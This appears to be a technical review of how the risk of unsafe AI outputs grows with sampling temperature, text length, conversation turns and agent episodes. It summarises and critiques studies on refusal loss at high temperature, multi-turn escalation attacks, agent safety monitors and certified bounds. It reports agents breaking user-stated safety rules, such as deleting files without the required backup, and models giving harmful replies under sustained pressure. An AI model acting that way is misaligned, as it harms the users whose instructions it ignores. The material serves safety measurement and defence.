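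| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The rounding differences mentioned earlier probably cause some of the flips at temperature 0, since Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to only 17.6% of the requests, and Llama to 73.4%. Claude, the judge, causes others. It labeled identical answers differently for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen's answers matched, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. For Llama, this happened with only 1 of 643 such requests.

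A flip also doesn't have to involve harm, because a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as one. When Larsen treated partial compliance as refusal, the share of requests with any flip across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The average rate of full compliance did not rise steadily with temperature either. It was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers became too incoherent to count as compliance. The reversal described above would also lower this rate, because a higher temperature makes a model less likely to comply with requests it usually grants. The published averages are not enough to separate these two causes.

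In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) found that the failure rate rose slightly but steadily with temperature. The model Gemma 3n E4B answered each test prompt 100 times per temperature and failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. If each answer depended on one choice between a safe and an unsafe token, with the same 7.6% risk for every prompt at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 would have cut the failure rate to 2.7%. A few prompts that fail almost every time could explain why the actual drop was much smaller. Failures were concentrated in this way in the paper's separate test of four models, where some prompts failed in all three attempts and most failed in none.

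### Preserving refusals at high temperatures

Researchers found, in work first released in 2023, that changing only the decoding settings could make safety-trained open models produce harmful answers much more often. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how many refusals newer models lose and proposed a way to preserve those refusals.

They first ran seven models with up to 27 billion parameters greedily on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to refuse. They then took the prompts that each model had refused and sampled ten answers to each at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. All models used truncation. Three classifiers decided by majority vote whether an answer was a refusal, and their verdict matched that of human annotators on 45 of 50 answers. At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers were still refusals. The rest includes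 garbled text, so the share of prompts with at least one *coherent* answer that was not a refusal is more informative:

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 with refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
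| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

Every model refused less often as the temperature rose, even though truncation had removed the least likely tokens. With its standard truncation, a top-p threshold of 0.9, Llama still produced garbled text in 70.5% of answers at a temperature of 1.5 and in nearly all at 2.0, so Howard and colleagues used a stricter truncation rule for it in the main test.

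The figures don't measure rates of harm, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts, and answering those is not a violation. The experiment was too small to test the steep growth that the formula predicts for very rare violations. Each model gave between 11,000 and 13,000 answers at each temperature, so if the risk of some violation rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand per answer, a model would produce about one more case.

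Refusal-gated decoding uses the fact that refusals tend to start in the same few ways. On the harmful prompts of one test set, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The decoder works as follows:

1. It generates the start of an answer greedily and compares it with a list of known refusal openings after each of the first three tokens.
2. If the text stops matching, the decoder discards it and samples a new answer from the prompt at the high temperature.
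3. If the text still matches, greedy decoding continues, and the decoder returns the finished refusal.

At a temperature of 2.0, this raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts that the model does not refuse. When the decoder detects a refusal, the answer no longer depends on random draws, so a user gains almost nothing by asking again. Most of the refusals that are still lost have unusual openings, which the decoder fails to detect. The share of greedy refusals it missed ranged from 2.5% for Llama to 20% for Qwen2.5, and it sampled those answers as usual.

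Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no protection when the greedy answer is harmful. It also leaves sampling unchanged when the greedy answer is harmless but not a refusal. For such prompts, between 0.7% and 1.4% of answers sampled at a temperature of 2.0 were harmful, depending on the model.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Users of several commercial models can no longer choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* as settings that the model ignores. It describes the same change for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, fixes the top-p threshold of kimi-k2.6 at 0.95 and also fixes its temperature.

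Whether users can set the temperature of an OpenAI model depends on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may not support every setting. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user requested a temperature of 0.1 and quotes the resulting error message, according to which the model accepts only the default of 1. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another user's table lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts a temperature when its reasoning is switched off.

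When the temperature is fixed, users cannot weaken refusals by raising it, but a cautious customer cannot lower it either. At a fixed temperature of 1, a token with a one-in-a-million probability keeps that probability, and anyone can still send the same request many times. Outside researchers cannot vary the temperature of these models, so they cannot repeat experiments like Larsen's on them. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still set any temperature.

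## Does the risk compound as if each token were an independent trial?

Even at a fixed temperature, the risk of a violation depends on the length of the text. The constant-hazard formula is the simplest model of this dependence, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has used it to argue that long outputs from language models are bound to go wrong. But error rates vary in practice, and the formula can be far too pessimistic or too optimistic. Differences between prompts matter a great deal for safety, because a small share of risky prompts can cause nearly all the violations.

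### What the argument assumes

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concludes that models that generate text one token at a time "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." without a major redesign. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

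Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%. Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no later token repairs an error. In a 2024 interview, LeCun called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

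Like the constant-hazard formula, the argument does not need independence. If the chance of a first error is at least e after every error-free history, the probability that an n-token answer is correct is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves a general version for outputs that only have to be close enough to a reference answer. The proof assumes that every step has a minimum error rate and that errors cannot be repaired later.

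LeCun's conclusion therefore holds only if the hazard has a lower bound high enough to matter, while bounding the risk from above requires an upper bound on the hazard. If we know only that the hazard lies between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, the risk over 10,000 tokens could be anything from 0.01% to more than 99.99%. Softmax provides a lower bound wherever an unsafe token exists, but it may be far too low to matter for any real text.

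The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent. Suppose that each of ten tokens has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The risk that at least one is unsafe is 65% if the ten events are independent, 10% if the tokens are always all safe or all unsafe, and 100% if exactly one token is unsafe in every output. The union bound adds the ten probabilities, which gives 100% in all three cases, so it is never below the true risk.

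*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum post, derives a related exponential law from the divergence between a model and the distribution it imitates, without referring to errors. If the two differ, typical texts from the model become exponentially less probable under the original distribution as they get longer. But an improbable text can still be correct. For example, a model that wrote "large" slightly too often in place of "big" would show the same decay.

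### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens differ greatly in importance. Most tokens follow from grammar and the text so far, while a few "key" tokens carry factual claims, logical steps or changes of topic. With k key tokens among n, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate of the key tokens and e_non the much lower rate of the others. The effect of length then depends mainly on how fast k grows. With e_key = 1% and e_non = 0, the formula gives these probabilities of a correct text:

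| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| square root of n | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| 10 times the natural logarithm of n | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| always 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, as in the last three rows. But their most direct evidence is a study in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If that share stays the same as texts get longer, the first row applies, and the decay is still exponential but about eleven times slower.

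The 9% is also the share of tokens that depend on distant context, which differs slightly from the share the formula should use, that of tokens whose failure would ruin the text. A token can depend on distant context without its failure ruining the text, and a harmful word can follow from the words just before it. The other 91% of tokens matter too unless their error rate is extremely low. At an error rate of 0.01% per token, they alone would reduce the chance of a correct text to 40% at 10,000 tokens.

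Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as a synthesis of other studies and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their formula shows how exponential decay could fail, but they have not fitted it to data.

### Accuracy that falls faster than the formula predicts

Results on some tasks are the opposite of what Arbuzov and colleagues expect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one simple operation N times. The models had to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices used in quantum mechanics. They could not use tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right. Most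 measurements used 100 problems per length.

If each operation failed at the same constant rate, accuracy would fall exponentially with N. Hou and colleagues rejected this on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed. They describe the collapse with

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is an accumulation factor. With α = 1, the formula is ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α were only between 1.003 and 1.10, but the exponent makes even a small excess over 1 matter. For β₀ = 0.1%, for example:

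| Operations | Accuracy with α = 1 | Accuracy with α = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 80.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 15.5% |
| 150 | 86.1% | 0.0005% |

At ten operations, the values in the two columns are almost impossible to tell apart in a test. In the experiments, accuracy fell to one half at lengths between 7 and 344 operations, depending on the model and the task.

Three other curves with a similar collapse fitted the data about as well as this formula, and one of them fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases. All four curves put the collapse at nearly the same length.

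Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps influence each other. However, the error rate in their formula depends on the total length of the task, so the fit does not show that errors become more likely as an answer proceeds. A model whose mistakes were independent, but more frequent at every position on larger problems, would produce the same curve. Whichever explanation is right, splitting the problem helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied Pauli strings in two separately prompted halves, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 to 136.

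Earlier mistakes could also raise the hazard directly, because they stay in the prefix. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this with a recurrence in which each step's failure probability is a base rate plus a small constant c times the sum of all earlier failure probabilities. The failure probability at step t is then the base rate times (1 + c)^(t−1). With c = 0.01, it is 2.7 times the base rate at step 100 and 143 times at step 500. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

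The hazard concerns only the first violation, so this mechanism can raise it only through mistakes that are not violations, such as a misread instruction or a gradual change of topic.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, call independent compounding a "useful null model", a baseline for comparison that experiments have not confirmed as a law. In one study they cover, models managed a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. Chen and colleagues see a split between good and catastrophic runs, and note that nobody can yet reliably predict which will derail.

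### Errors can be repaired, but violations count

LeCun's critics often reply that models correct themselves. Miranda proposes testing this with a two-state model, in which a text goes off track with probability e per token and recovers with probability r per token. The chance that the text is on track after many tokens then approaches r/(e + r). With e = 1% and r = 10%, this is 91% for long texts, while (1 − e)ⁿ gives 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. Miranda does not report data on which model fits better.

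The chance that the text was *never* off track is still 0.004%. In a mathematical proof, only the final version matters, so a checker that sends the model back after a mistake can make a long proof reliable. But a safety violation cannot be undone once it has reached a reader or a program, so the objection from self-correction applies to safety violations only if the system withholds the text until a check is complete.

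The (1 − e)ⁿ formula assumes that later tokens cannot repair an error and that the hazard is constant, meaning that each token has the same probability of introducing the first error if none has occurred yet. For safety, the first assumption holds largely by definition, and the constant hazard is the weaker assumption.

### Where in a response do violations begin?

For harmful requests, much of the risk depends on how the response opens. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities at the first few tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to the size of the training updates. Each training example raises the score of the correct next token, but raises it less when that token is already probable. Once a response begins with "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training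 assigns high probability to the rest of the refusal, so safety training changes little at later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two Llama models without safety training, the probability of the next token in the given response rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The pattern was the same for refusals and harmful answers, so either kind of response tends to continue once it has begun. Their theorem assumes probabilities close to 1, but they accept values around 0.5 as support. Such values would weaken the training signal at later tokens without removing it.

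The decision to refuse can come after the start of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it commits to an answer. The changes from training then spread over the assessment, peak near the decision and fade afterwards. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that models also retain information about safety later in a response. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn reveals a strong signal of whether the text so far is harmful.

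The opening may settle whether a response will be harmful, but the first harmful words usually come later. In *Kelp* (2025), a language model located the first harmful word in each harmful response, and it was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of them. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 813 unsafe responses, each labelled with the sentence where the unsafe content begins. In 91% of the responses, that was the first sentence. The two findings are compatible because a first sentence can be longer than ten words and, as Kavumba and colleagues note, the labelled sentence typically begins with neutral wording. The studies also used different responses and labelling methods.

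Automatic monitors can misplace the start of a violation. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 responses. Two monitors trained on token-level labels tended to raise the alarm earlier. Some early alarms may be mistakes, but others may be justified forecasts. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but is likely to lead to them. Here q, the probability of an eventual violation, rises before the violation occurs.

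For example, suppose 1% of responses take a harmful turn at the start. In those responses, each token has a 5% chance of causing a violation if none has occurred yet. All other responses stay safe. The overall risk is 0.4% after ten tokens and levels off at 1%. If we measured only the first ten tokens and assumed a constant hazard, we would predict a risk of 33% for 1,000 tokens.

### Mixing safe and risky prompts

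Differences between prompts have the same effect. Suppose that 1% of prompts have a hazard of 10⁻³ at every token and the other 99% have a hazard of 10⁻⁸. The average hazard at the first token is almost exactly 10⁻⁵. If we put this average into the constant-hazard formula, we get the middle column below. The correct method is to calculate the risk for each group of prompts and then take the average:

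| Tokens | Risk from the average hazard | True average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.095% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.10% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1.99% |

At 10,000 tokens, the formula overstates the risk by a factor of more than nine. By then, almost all the risky prompts have produced a violation, and each prompt counts only once. The true risk hardly rises between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, because only the safe group is still adding to it.

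The constant-hazard formula is exact for each prompt in this example, so the only error comes from averaging the hazards before applying it. Averaging first never understates the risk when each prompt has its own constant hazard, because doubling a prompt's hazard less than doubles its chance of a violation.

The average hazard also appears to fall along the text, although no prompt becomes safer. Almost none of the texts that reach 10,000 tokens without a violation come from risky prompts, and the average hazard among these texts is about 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of its initial value. A falling hazard in pooled data is therefore not evidence that a model gets safer as the text gets longer.

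Over 10,000 tokens, the risk is 0.01% for a safe prompt and more than 99.99% for a risky one, so the average risk of 1% describes neither group. Broadwater found that some prompts failed in every attempt while most never did, which suggests a similar split.

### The worst prefix sets the barrier bound

The martingale bound W(start) + cK requires the drift limit c to hold at every safe prefix. With the 0-or-1 score behind the union bound, c must be at least the highest hazard at any safe prefix. In the mixed-prompt example, that hazard is 10⁻³, so the bound for 10,000 tokens is 10, which is vacuous. The version with the factor α gives a bound above 99.99%. Both bounds are the same for the safe prompts, whose true risk is 0.01%.

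The problem can be worse within a single text. In the earlier example of a rule against long words, the hazard jumps towards 1 after "mortg". If the model can reach even one such prefix, however rarely, c must be close to 1 and the bound is useless after one token.

A better score distinguishes risky prompts from safe ones. Let W be 1 from the start for a risky prompt, and for a safe prompt let it be 0 until a violation occurs and 1 afterwards. W stays at 1 for risky prompts and rises by an average of 10⁻⁸ per token for safe ones, so c = 10⁻⁸ is enough. The bound is then 0.01% for a safe prompt and an uninformative 100% for a risky one. Averaged over all prompts, it is 1.01%, which matches the true risk.

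The same idea works for prefixes in general. Choose a set of exceptional prefixes and let c be the highest hazard at all the others. Then

risk over K steps ≤ cK + probability of ever reaching an exceptional prefix

The proof splits the violations into those with an exceptional prefix and those without, as the earlier inequality for barrier error does, and the union bound limits the probability of those without to cK. In the example of the harmful turn, the exceptional prefixes are the harmful openings and c is 0, so the bound is the correct 1%.

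This bound requires proof that exceptional prefixes are rare and that the hazard is low everywhere else. A classifier that sorts prompts into safe and risky does not prove either, because a single misclassified prompt with a hazard of 10⁻³ raises c back to 10⁻³. The probability of reaching an exceptional prefix also depends on who writes the prompts. If an attacker sends only prompts from the risky group, the average of 1% no longer applies, and the seemingly pessimistic bound with α = 0.999 is exact for that attacker's texts.

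## How does the risk grow over conversations and agent episodes?

A chatbot may write dozens of replies in one conversation, and an agent may call tools hundreds of times in one episode. Instead of counting tokens, one can count turns, tool calls or only the occasions when a violation is possible. The formulas for accumulated risk work with any of these units, as long as the hazard is measured per the same unit. But the hazard is much easier to bound for some units than for others.

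### Turns and opportunities

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count safety-critical opportunities, such as the moments when an agent could delete a file. If an agent has a 1% chance of a violation each time it deletes something, a 100-turn episode has a 1% risk with one deletion and a 39% risk with 50.

LeCun's argument relied on a constant lower bound on the hazard. Shen and colleagues allow the lower bound to vary. If the hazard at opportunity k is at least εₖ after every safe history, then

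probability of no violation in n opportunities ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) ⋯ (1 − εₙ) ≤ exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ))

If the sum of the εₖ grows without limit, a violation eventually occurs with probability 1. For example, if the hazard at opportunity k is 1/(k + 1), the chance of staying safe through n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero. A positive hazard at every opportunity doesn't guarantee a violation, because the hazards can shrink too quickly. If they are 1/2ᵏ, the chance of staying safe never falls below about 29%.

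The number of turns can still matter, because a long history may raise the hazard at a later opportunity. Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 scenarios. In one of them, a user asks an agent to delete a data file but to create a backup first. Unrelated chat follows, and then the user asks the agent to resume the task. The long version of the chat has 56 to 160 messages. In some runs the user repeats the safety rule at the end, and in others the agent has to remember it. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in the following shares of runs:

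| | User repeats the rule | User does not repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The length of the chat mattered only when the agent had to recall the rule, and the chat offered no opportunity for a violation. A constant hazard per message would instead have made both long versions equally risky. For the six other models tested, the rate in the lower right cell was between 8.9% and 31.1%.

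Shen and colleagues also built a defence, STAR-Guard, in which a language model stores each safety rule the user states and adds the rule to later requests where it applies. A conventional program then checks every proposed action against the active rules before it runs. GPT-5.5 committed no violations in 515 runs with this defence. The hazard is zero for actions the check covers, so they add no risk. But the check can cover an action only if the language model has noticed the rule and recognised that it applies. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, 1.9% of runs still ended in a violation.

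### Do agents fail less often as a task goes on?

The best-known data on long episodes cover failures to complete a task, not safety violations. The research organisation METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering and related fields, and measures each task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time.

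Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of human time. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord argued that this would happen if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them ruins the whole.

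In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant for k = 1, falls for k < 1 and rises for k > 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord changed his mind in response, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by 60% each time the elapsed time grows tenfold.

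The shape makes a large difference to predictions far from the 50% horizon. For a horizon of one hour, the formulas give these probabilities of success:

| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With k = 1, the agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but with k = 0.6 only on tasks of up to 3 seconds. The 3-second figure is very uncertain, because METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

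These curves do not show that the hazard falls *within* a task. As with the mixture of safe and risky prompts, the average hazard falls if tasks differ in difficulty, even when each task's hazard is constant. Ord pointed out this possibility in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that any Weibull curve with a shape of at most 1 can arise from constant hazards that differ between tasks. It can even arise if the hazard rises within every task.

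Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Suppose each task has its own difficulty Z, and a run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ). Two independent runs then both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)ᵏ)

This is the probability that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Comparing the two success curves therefore gives k without knowing any task's difficulty. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For several of the strongest models, the estimates suggested a rising one.

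The method assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this by asking Qwen3-8B to do chains of simple calculations. The model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs with 24 steps, but it got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs with 48 steps, although those steps were identical. The difference was even larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for much of the effect. If METR's longer tasks also make their first steps harder, the estimates of k are too high. METR's data therefore do not settle whether the hazard rises or falls.

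A benchmark can measure the hazard directly by recording when each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) did this with a test of patience in which a model has to keep choosing to wait instead of eating. Even on this simple task, the shape of the hazard over time varied between models. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first two or three simulated minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B's peaked once early on and again after minute 14.

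None of these results carries over to safety without new measurements, because an agent can fail a task harmlessly or complete it while breaking a safety rule, as GPT-5.5 did in some of the runs with a long history.

### Unsafe replies in long conversations

For conversations, researchers usually report the share of unsafe replies at each turn. This share is not the hazard, because it includes conversations that had already gone wrong. *TAF-MED* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate both. It covers 4,000 medical conversations of three turns each, in which users declare that they intend to treat themselves:

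| Turn | Unsafe replies | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 53.7% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 16.6% |

The first reply was fully safe in 2,915 conversations. Of these, 1,565 had an unsafe second reply, and 224 of the remaining 1,350 had an unsafe third reply. With the hazards, the product formula gives a 71.6% risk of at least one unsafe reply, which matches the observed share. Treating the shares of unsafe replies as independent hazards would give 87%.

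The hazard rises at the second turn, when the user follows up, and then drops. The data combine models and requests with different risks, so the drop is not evidence that any model became safer.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer conversations. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, with a second copy of the same model playing a user who kept pressing for an answer. A classifier labelled 85–100% of first replies safe. That share fell to 38–61% at the sixth reply and 15–44% at the 51st.

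These shares give a lower bound on the trajectory risk, although they are not hazards either. A conversation whose latest reply is a violation contains at least one violation, so at least 39% to 62% of the conversations contained a violation by the sixth reply, and at least 56% to 85% by the 51st. In four of the six combinations of model and request, every first reply was safe, so a hazard estimated from first replies would have implied zero risk for conversations of any length. The experiment shows that testing single replies can miss most of the risk, but it used only two requests and so does not give a general failure rate.

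### Agent episodes as a Markov chain

An agent can also cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look harmless. It might read customer records, write a summary and then send an email that contains the records. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models such episodes with an absorbing Markov chain, which has at least one state that it can never leave. Here, that state is a violation.

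They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment and collected 357 episodes. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. Fixed rules turn these three facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The share of episodes with a violation depended almost entirely on the type of task:

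| Type of task | Episodes | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging code | 67 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Handling data | 100 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |

The 100% figure is probably too high, because the labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used rather than on what it wrote. An email sent after the agent read sensitive data could count as a violation even if the email contained none of that data.

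For all tasks together, the estimated chain has these probabilities for the next step:

| Present level | Stays at this level | Rises to a higher level short of a violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 93% | – | 7% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that a violation eventually occurs with probability 1 from every risk level, because in their estimated chain the risk level never falls, every level can lead to a violation, and there is no state for a finished task. An agent at the critical level therefore has a 7% chance of a violation at every step, and its chance of remaining safe for n steps is 0.93ⁿ, which tends to zero.

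In reality, 171 of the 357 episodes ended without a violation. If we add a "finished" state that an agent at the critical level reaches with a probability of 13% per step, the agent's chance of ever committing a violation falls from 100% to 7/(7 + 13), or 35%. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents normally complete their tasks and stop, and recommend calculating the risk over a limited number of steps.

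The combined model is misleading even over five steps. It gives a 46% risk of a violation from the mild level but only 30% from the critical level, again because it mixes different types of task. Many of the episodes at the mild level are communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. Using a separate chain for each type of task removes the contradiction. The five-step risk from the mild level is then 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in the two technical categories.

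Dhodapkar and Pishori used the separate chains to build a monitor that raises an alarm when the predicted risk is too high. On 72 test episodes, it detected 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe episodes. The type of task alone could explain this result. Because they split the episodes in proportion to type and outcome, the test set should contain 20 communication episodes and 20 data-handling episodes, with 36 violations among them. Raising an alarm for all 40 would catch 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe episodes, which gives the same percentages. The monitor's detection rate is therefore not evidence that the chains can predict which episodes of a given type will go wrong.

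### A certified bound for k turns

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, set out to prove how long a conversation with an attacker stays safe. Let p be the lowest probability that the next turn is safe, over every safe state of the conversation and every message the attacker may send. Then

probability of staying safe for k turns ≥ pᵏ

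For p = 0.95, the bound is 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. A target of 90% allows only two turns. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound exists without further assumptions, because this one is exact for a system with a constant hazard.

To improve on this, they group similar conversations into "modes" and assume that a conversation rarely moves from one mode to another. If a turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, a turn that changes the mode is safe with probability at least γ, and at most τ of the k turns change the mode, the bound is

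(1 − δ)^(k−τ) γ^τ

provided that the modes do not overlap. For 20 turns, three changes of mode, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.7, this gives 24%. Liu and colleagues compare it with 0.9²⁰, or 12%. However, p is the minimum over all turns, including those that change the mode. If 0.7 is the true minimum for such turns, p cannot be 0.9, and the simple bound is at most 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. The improvement comes from the limit of three changes. An attacker who could change the mode at every turn would bring the bound back down to 0.08%.

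Liu and colleagues propose a second property, safety persistence. The safety margin of a conversation is the distance of its state from the nearest unsafe state. A system has (α, β)-persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state both is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. They prove that the conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ, and present this as an improvement on pᵏ for β greater than p.

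By definition, β cannot be greater than p. The persistence event requires the next state to be safe and adds a further condition, so it cannot be more probable than safety alone. This holds for every state and attacker, including the worst case, where the probability of safety is p. With exact values, βᵏ is therefore never better than pᵏ.

In their experiments the estimate of β is nevertheless slightly higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. This can happen because they estimate β as the share of sampled turns that meet the condition, which is an average, while p is meant to be a minimum. If 99% of the sampled situations are safe with probability 0.8 and the remaining 1% are never safe, the average is 0.79, but an attacker who can steer the conversation into that 1% succeeds every time. Liu and colleagues use the lower end of a confidence interval for β, which accounts for sampling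 error but not for the gap between an average and a minimum.

They tested six models with two attacks. One makes random edits of up to five characters, and the other escalates from harmless questions to the harmful request by following fixed templates. The results for two of the models were:

| Model | Turns | pᵏ | Reported bound | Safe under random edits | Safe under escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
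| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 30% | 22% |

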